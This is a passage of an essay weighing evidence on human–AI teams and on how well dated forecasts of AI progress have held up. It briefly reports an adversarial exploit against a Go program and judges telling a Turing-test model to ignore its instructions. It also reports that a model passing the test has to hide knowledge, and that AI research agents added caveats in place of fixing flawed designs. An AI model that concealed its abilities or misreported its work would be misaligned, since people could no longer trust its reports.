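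This is good evidence that better computers make people more capable, which is one premise of the feedback-loop argument. The professionals had no computer at the board, so the improvement was in their own play. But the machines stayed ahead and no longer needed human players to learn from. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. People still designed the program, but Go players gained far more from the machines than they contributed to them.

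A person with a computer's help can sometimes beat a program that has overtaken human players. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program that would defeat any professional in ordinary play. He surrounded its stones in a way that it failed to recognise. He had no computer to help him during the games, but another program had found the weakness by playing millions of games against the Go program. Researchers have since tried to remove the weakness through training, with only partial success.

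### Human–AI teams in experiments

Most work lacks the exact rules and clear winners of board games. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on other tasks. It combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

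Teams of people and computers scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 74 per cent of people working alone, but only about 41 per cent of results from the stronger of the two.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone |
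|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19, not statistically significant |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The last two rows matter most for the feedback-loop argument. Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments they cite, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and teams scored 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and teams scored 69 per cent, four percentage points below the AI. The formula above gives a loss of that size if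 people overruled the AI on a fifth of the reviews and were right on only 40 per cent of those.

Someone who thinks people can keep up might reply that the experiments used a poor way of working. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average was positive, at 0.22, though with so few results it could be due to chance. The participants may also have had too little opportunity to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which reanalyses the same 74 papers, finds tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also had this feedback, and with losses when they did not. The amateurs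 who won the 2005 chess tournament had years of such feedback on their programs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same overall pattern for generative AI, such as language models, in 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so the figures do not show that it is growing. Teams that divided the work between the person and the AI did better by this second comparison than other teams did.

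AI agents carried out the 2026 search and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A more serious limitation is that 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 per cent, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Most researchers still test whether AI helps people, and their results cannot show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

### Programming and laboratory work

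The best-known trial of programmers has the same limitation. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers working on large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

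METR, the organisation behind the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks in an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits in 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

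Other methods give larger but less reliable estimates. METR analyzed 5,305 work sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and the results suggested that AI had made them about 1.5 to 13 times faster, but a language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Respondents to a METR survey estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

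Programmers therefore appear to be gaining from AI, and more than they did in early 2025. Neither trial gave the same tasks to an AI working alone, so neither shows whether programmers are keeping up with it.

A language model working alone cannot do hands-on laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. More of the AI users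 succeeded at growing cells (69 against 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Language models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but the participants often failed to get correct genetic sequences from them and rated YouTube more helpful than any of the models. A capable model therefore does not automatically make its user capable. Models have improved since mid-2025, and novices benefit from them in different ways than experts do, but people still do the physical work in this field.

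### Persuasion and open-ended research

Persuasion by text shows the opposite pattern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. One group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

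The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters used more facts but were only one point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. Go professionals had improved with the help of superhuman programs, but that took years.

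The debaters tied with an AI that was limited to messages as short and slow as theirs. Normally it produced 294 words almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slow rate at which people produce words, a limit Engelbart described in 1962, therefore seems to explain most of the AI's usual advantage. The debaters had no AI help during the conversations, so the experiments did not test human–AI teams. A debater could match the AI by sending its replies unread, but would add nothing. One who read and edited every reply would have to improve the replies enough to make up for the lost speed.

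People remain ahead in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days for each paper and $3,000 to spend on AI models, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

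The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, drew conclusions from small or artificial data sets, and stopped with more than half of their money unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. Repeating one project with another company's model produced similar failures.

Two cases cannot establish a general rule. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The original research had taken months, while the agents worked for six days. Still, the agents lacked the judgement to notice that an approach had failed, and a human partner could have supplied it. Research in 2026 therefore looks rather like chess in 2005, when machines calculated superbly and people could recognise the machines' mistakes.

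### Skill that remains without the tool

People can perform better with a tool but get worse at doing the same task without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The study covered 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

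The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients differed, and the doctors may have been busier after the change. A randomised trial of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, also published in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, gives stronger evidence of cause. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent better on the practice problems than those who had none, but 17 per cent worse when they later took an exam without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers improved practice scores even more and did little or no harm to exam scores.

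Go professionals, by contrast, improved after machines surpassed them. They study with programs but must compete without them, so they have to learn whatever they want to use in a game. A doctor who relies on AI during an examination has less need to learn what it detects. The students' results suggest that how people use the tool matters more than whether they use it.

Loss of skill weakens the feedback-loop argument in two ways. First, better computers do not always make people more capable, even if the two together do better work. Second, the pair may perform worse, because a person needs skill to know when the computer is wrong. In the formula, a doctor who loses practice is right less often when overruling the AI, so the AI could overtake the pair without improving.

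### Different dates in different fields

| Field | Has the computer alone passed unaided people? | Does a person still improve on the computer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, between 1997 and 2005 | Yes in 2005, but with little sign of it now |
| Go | Yes, in 2016 or 2017 | Rarely, by exploiting a known weakness |
| Decisions in experiments | On many tasks | Usually not, where the computer is better |
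| Persuasion by text | Yes, by 2026 | Not tested |
| Programming on mature projects | Not tested in the trials | Not tested in the trials |
| Laboratory biology | No | Yes, because the work needs hands |
| Open-ended AI research | Not in the two cases tested in 2026 | Probably, by supplying judgement |

These results count against the claim that people with computers will always stay ahead. In chess, people now add almost nothing to the computer's play. In the experiments on decisions, adding people to an AI that outperformed them usually made the result worse. The results also count against the claim that human and machine contributions are impossible to separate, since researchers separate them whenever they test people alone, computers alone and the two together.

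But the results support people who deny that there is a single year of overtaking. Even a forecaster who knew the exact date for every field would have to decide how much each field counts before naming one year for all of them. Suppose that there are ten fields and that computers alone overtake people using computers in one field every four years, from 2010 to 2046. If all ten fields count equally, computers are ahead in half of human work by 2026. If the last two fields make up half of all work, that point comes in 2038. If the forecaster requires computers to be ahead in every field, the year is 2046.

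The comparison may also become harder. Chess and Go tournaments forbid outside help, so there will always be unaided players to compare with machines. Programming has no such rule, and METR is already struggling to find developers who will work without AI. If few people practise a skill unaided, researchers can still compare computers with people who use them, but they may need old records to judge how good people were on their own.

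## How dated forecasts have fared and what forecasters date now

Even if computers overtake people at different times in different fields, a forecaster can still name a year for one specific milestone. Earlier forecasts give some idea of how much to trust such a year. Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, and they have come true more often than guesses would, but much less often than he says.

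### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded his own forecasts for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He often quotes a success rate of 86 per cent, which counts the essentially correct predictions as successes.

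Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" if he expected them to come true within a year or two, arguing that the book had specified decades, not years. But in an interview with Fortune (2017) he said that 78 per cent had been right "exactly to the year". He therefore treated 2009 as exact for predictions that succeeded and approximate for those that were late. He named self-driving cars as the miss in that interview.

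He also interpreted his own words generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get close to that number, he counted the printer on a person's desk and expected chips with several processors to make up the difference.

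Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, wanted graders with no stake in the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. He recruited them on the forum LessWrong and on Reddit, according to his companion post on the method. Eighteen people volunteered and nine took part, each rating the statements in a different random order. A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a site called Youtopia, rated the forecasts more harshly.

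Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports considerably worse results.

| Grader | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
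| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Most of the remainder in each row consists of predictions that Kurzweil called partly correct or that volunteers could not decide.

Part of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers comes from how they counted. A false claim with three others that depend on it might count as one failure in Kurzweil's tally and four on Armstrong's list. But this cannot explain most of the gap. Even if all 25 extra statements on Armstrong's list were false, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74 per cent of the total.

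The rest must come from judgement. Readers of Armstrong's post suggested that Kurzweil thinks new technologies are more widespread than they are, and that the volunteers may not have heard of some that already existed. They also noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call something "common" once a shop sold it. For example, Kurzweil wrote that nobody could buy a speech-translating telephone in June 2009, but that several phones had popular translation apps by December. The grade for that prediction depends on what the grader thinks "commonly used" means.

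None of these gradings accounts for how hard each prediction was. One volunteer gave the example of a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would remain conventional. The volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, so an ambitious failure and a trivial success cancelled out. Many of the predictions are also linked, so a single error about the speed of computers can make a dozen other predictions wrong.

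Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems fair for 2009, since many of the statements were specific and it is hard to get 40 per cent of such predictions right by luck ten years ahead. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 24 per cent. Five statements about lifelike virtual presence or touch were rejected outright by every volunteer who graded them. Two others, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were temporarily true in 2020 because of the pandemic.

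A reader who had followed both gradings thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation in conversation arrived roughly when he said they would, but carbon nanotube computers did not. One would expect the reverse from Kurzweil's method, which forecasts hardware from a measured trend and has much less to measure for software.

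His forecasts of machine intelligence also look better when compared with those of his contemporaries. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. About 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

### Whether computing kept to his curve

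Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on the price of computing, which by his own 2024 figures has fallen more slowly than his 2005 formula predicted. In a 2022 study for the research institute Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu measured an even slower decline across 470 graphics processors (the type of chip on which most AI runs) released between 2006 and 2021.

| Source of the trend | Doubling time | Increase over 18 years |
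|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2005 formula | 12 months | 220,000 times |
| Kurzweil's 2024 figures | 16 months | 11,200 times |
| Epoch AI, processors common in AI research | 25 months | about 410 times |
| Epoch AI, all graphics processors | 30 months | about 160 times |

The Epoch AI figures count calculations at a fixed precision. Newer chips run roughly ten times faster when they use shorter, less precise numbers, which are accurate enough for many AI programs. Including that gain raises the third row to about 4,000 times, which is within a factor of three of Kurzweil's recent figure but still far below the result of the 2005 formula.

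The price and speed of one graphics card show how far computing has fallen behind Kurzweil's formula for the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys. In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, its fastest graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999. At that price, $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^13 cps at standard 32-bit precision and about 8 × 10^14 cps at 4-bit precision, the lowest the card supports. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10^16 cps for that date. It puts the 32-bit figure in late 2015 and the 4-bit figure in mid-2019. After twenty years, computing was therefore between five and nine years behind the formula, and adjusting for inflation changes this by less than a year.

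The shortfall matters much less for 2029 than for 2045. Kurzweil put the human brain's capacity at 10^16 cps, which at 4-bit precision would cost about $12,000 in these cards. An AI company can easily afford that, though it is twelve times his price of $1,000. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Cheaper chips accounted for only about 1.4-fold growth a year, so most of the increase came from developers buying more chips and running them longer.

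The 2045 calculation depends on $1,000 buying 10^26 calculations per second. If performance per dollar doubled every sixteen months from the card's 4-bit level, that would happen in about 2074. At the rate Epoch AI found for chips common in AI research, it would happen in about 2101.

### The bet on 2029

Kurzweil's earlier date is the subject of a public bet. In 2002 he and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

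Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer has to succeed in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must think it is human.
- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

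A computer that nobody could distinguish from a person might still fail the ranking, because it must in effect finish in the top half, with ties counting in its favour. Each session includes at least three such trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet also address the objection that human ability keeps changing. They define a human as a biological person, as people understood the term in 2001, whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an implant or an external computer. The definition covers the judges as well as the contestants, so no judge may ask an AI model which candidate is the machine. This fixed baseline means the bet can have a winner even if people and computers have become inseparable everywhere else by 2029.

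The strongest evidence so far comes from experiments first reported in 2025. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 students and online workers held five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, was picked 56 per cent of the time. Given only basic instructions, the two models were picked 36 and 38 per cent of the time, respectively. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of them were paying attention.

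Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games and 205 new participants. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59 per cent of its games, and Llama again won 56 per cent. Other researchers have since reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) that a model passed in Finland, though they ask whether it would pass in other social settings.

| | Kurzweil and Kapor's bet | Jones and Bergen's experiments |
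|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | Two hours with each candidate | 5 or 15 minutes with both at once |
| Judges | Three people chosen by a committee | Students and online workers |
| People for comparison | Three | One |
| Standard | Convince two judges and rank level with two people | Win about half the games |

These results make a Kurzweil win more likely but do not settle the bet. The rules would probably allow the instructions to play a character, since they let every candidate invent a life history. The judges are a bigger obstacle. Only 12 per cent of participants tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning, and most made small talk. Those who tried to trick the model, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions, identified the person more often. The bet's expert judges, with two hours for each candidate, could try many such tricks. Jones and Bergen suggest experiments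 with experts and games lasting an hour or more.

They also doubt that the test measures intelligence and think it mainly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Judges often identified the real person because that person did not know something, so to pass, a model has to hide part of its knowledge. A machine could therefore be more capable than people in most fields and still lose Kurzweil his bet.

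When the chatbot Eugene Goostman was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). But he has also prepared a defence in case he loses his bet with Kapor. In a film he made about his predictions, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil argues in his 2010 essay that his own forecast would still be "essentially correct", because his critics expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. That is a reasonable comparison with his critics, but the bet is on a specific year, which is useful only if a later pass counts as a failed forecast.

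He has since changed his prediction for 2029. He told the *Observer* in June 2024 that human-level AI means matching the most skilled people in a given field, whereas the Turing test compares a machine with ordinary people. He expected AI to meet this harder standard in most respects by 2029, but said some skills, such as writing the best screenplays, might take a few more years. By late 2026, AI models had met it in some kinds of mathematics but not in open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed to notice when an approach was not working.

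In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the pass mark of his test, though people often confuse the two. In an online game the paper describes, players who chatted with a bot for two minutes recognised it 60 per cent of the time. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators identified the person only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5. Turing's prediction came true roughly 25 years later than he expected.

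### Always twenty years away

One forecaster's record is weak evidence about dated forecasts in general, so Armstrong and Sotala studied a larger group in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They took a collection of predictions dating back to 1950 and removed those that didn't say when human-level AI would arrive, such as claims about what would follow if somebody built it. Of the 95 that remained, more than a third placed its arrival between about 15 and 25 years after the forecaster made the prediction.

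If forecasters in the 1960s and the 2000s both say "in about twenty years", readers can learn little from that figure about when the event will happen. Forecasters may favor twenty years because it is near enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to check soon.

Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which suggested that knowing about AI did not help. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the mistake to how they built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts compared the groups again, people working specifically on human-level AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. This does not show that they know more, because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

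Some also suspect that forecasters place the event just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed in the 1990s that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers expected this to become possible around the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly named the pattern after them both.

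Some well-known forecasts fall within the forecaster's likely lifetime. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029, one of his forecast dates. Vinge, born in 1944, would have been 86 at the end of his forecast period, but he died in 2024. Kurzweil's 2045 date fits less clearly because he would be 97, though he expects medicine to greatly extend his life.

Armstrong and Sotala tested Maes and Garreau's claim by comparing each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy. If the claim were right, the dates should cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, and younger people should choose later years. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. A habit of saying "about twenty years" explains the famous cases just as well, because anyone under sixty will probably live that long.

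A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), examined five well-known forecasts, including those in Kurzweil's 1999 book. It concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that explicit models do better than personal judgement, and that forecasters should express more uncertainty.

### Defined milestones and ranges of dates

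Many forecasters now follow that last piece of advice and no longer try to date "the singularity". They describe an event in enough detail for others to tell whether it has happened, then spread their probability over many years. Their median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two widely quoted questions about when general AI will arrive. The first is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of language understanding, and learn an old video game. The second is about the "first general AI system", which must write computer code, answer expert questions in many subjects, pass a two-hour Turing test with informed judges, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car.

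In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the easier milestone was June 2028. In July, the median for the harder one was November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was the middle of 2028. The definition avoids one of the difficulties that the feedback-loop argument raises, because managers only need to know which loss would hurt the company more, and nobody has to measure human and machine intelligence on a single scale.

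The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, sets a much higher standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among the experts on its panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

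FRI asked for those years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely. Someone who held the experts' median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent (half of 80), and their overall median would be later than 2050.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | When forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | June 2028 | June 2026 |
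| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 | July 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | 2047 | Spring 2026 |
| FRI experts | AGI, if it arrives by 2100 | 2050 | Spring 2026 |

The rows of this table describe four different events, so it would be misleading to read them as a disagreement of more than twenty years about when AI will reach the human level.

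### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Comparing similar groups' answers to different questions can help separate the effects of definition and pace. On Metaculus, the forecast date for the harder milestone is a little over two years later than the date for weakly general AI. The effect of definition can vary, however. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the test in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). They gave only a 13 per cent chance that an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website by the same date, though just 65 people had answered the retail question.

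In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the forecast date depended heavily on the wording of the question. Asked when machines working without help could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a combined median of 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they gave 2116, which is 69 years later, although the answers ought to be close because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

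Forecasts also differ between groups answering the same question. FRI's experts and superforecasters differ by three years on AGI. In a 2022 FRI tournament, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both groups could agree on what a gold medal was, so the five-year gap reflects different views of how fast AI would progress.

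The middle half of the Metaculus distribution for its harder milestone spans more than eight years, several times the gap between the median dates for its two milestones. For Metaculus users, then, the speed of progress is a larger source of uncertainty than the choice between those two definitions.

It is harder to tell how much of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and FRI comes from their definitions and how much from disagreement between the two groups. FRI's definition covers every office profession, whereas a system could meet all the Metaculus criteria without being able to replace a good lawyer. But Metaculus requires a robot, and FRI does not. Judging by the 2023 survey, definitions could account for the whole gap, but finding out would require asking both groups the same question.

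Kurzweil's two dates are 16 years apart, but Metaculus users expect a much shorter interval between comparable stages. They expect superintelligent AI to arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from about 8 months to almost ten years. Superintelligence is not the same as Kurzweil's singularity, but if these forecasts are right, people will have to deal with machines far beyond the human level well before 2045.

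### Dates that moved

Forecasters of AI have a history of optimism, but in recent years many of them have been too cautious. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, five years before the experts in FRI's tournament expected it and ten years before the superforecasters did. Because the participants had given probabilities, FRI could measure the error. A common measure is the Brier score:

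score = (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal by 2025, which scores 0.95. The experts' 8.6 per cent scores 0.84. An uninformed guess of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

FRI found the same tendency on other AI benchmarks, so the evidence is not limited to a single question. In 2026 it said recent results suggested that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the panel's 2050, though people who underestimate test scores could still be right about how long AI will take to match every profession.

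AI researchers have also moved their dates earlier. Their combined median forecast for when machines will do every task better than people was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. A 13-year change in one year suggests that the original forecast was based on little firm knowledge.

Forecasters have moved their dates later too. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress, in April 2025, his own median for AGI was 2028. That November he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. By April 2026 he had moved his median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the tasks that AI could complete was doubling faster than he had assumed.

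Kokotajlo's changes to his forecast were smaller than the uncertainty he had stated, and a forecaster who learns something new ought to change the forecast, though critics sometimes treat such changes as proof that the dates mean nothing. Kurzweil has kept both of his dates, 2029 and 2045. The earlier one has come to look more plausible as AI improved, and many people who once considered it absurd now give dates close to it. He has kept 2045 even though computing has become cheaper more slowly than his formula predicted, which by his own method should have moved the date later.
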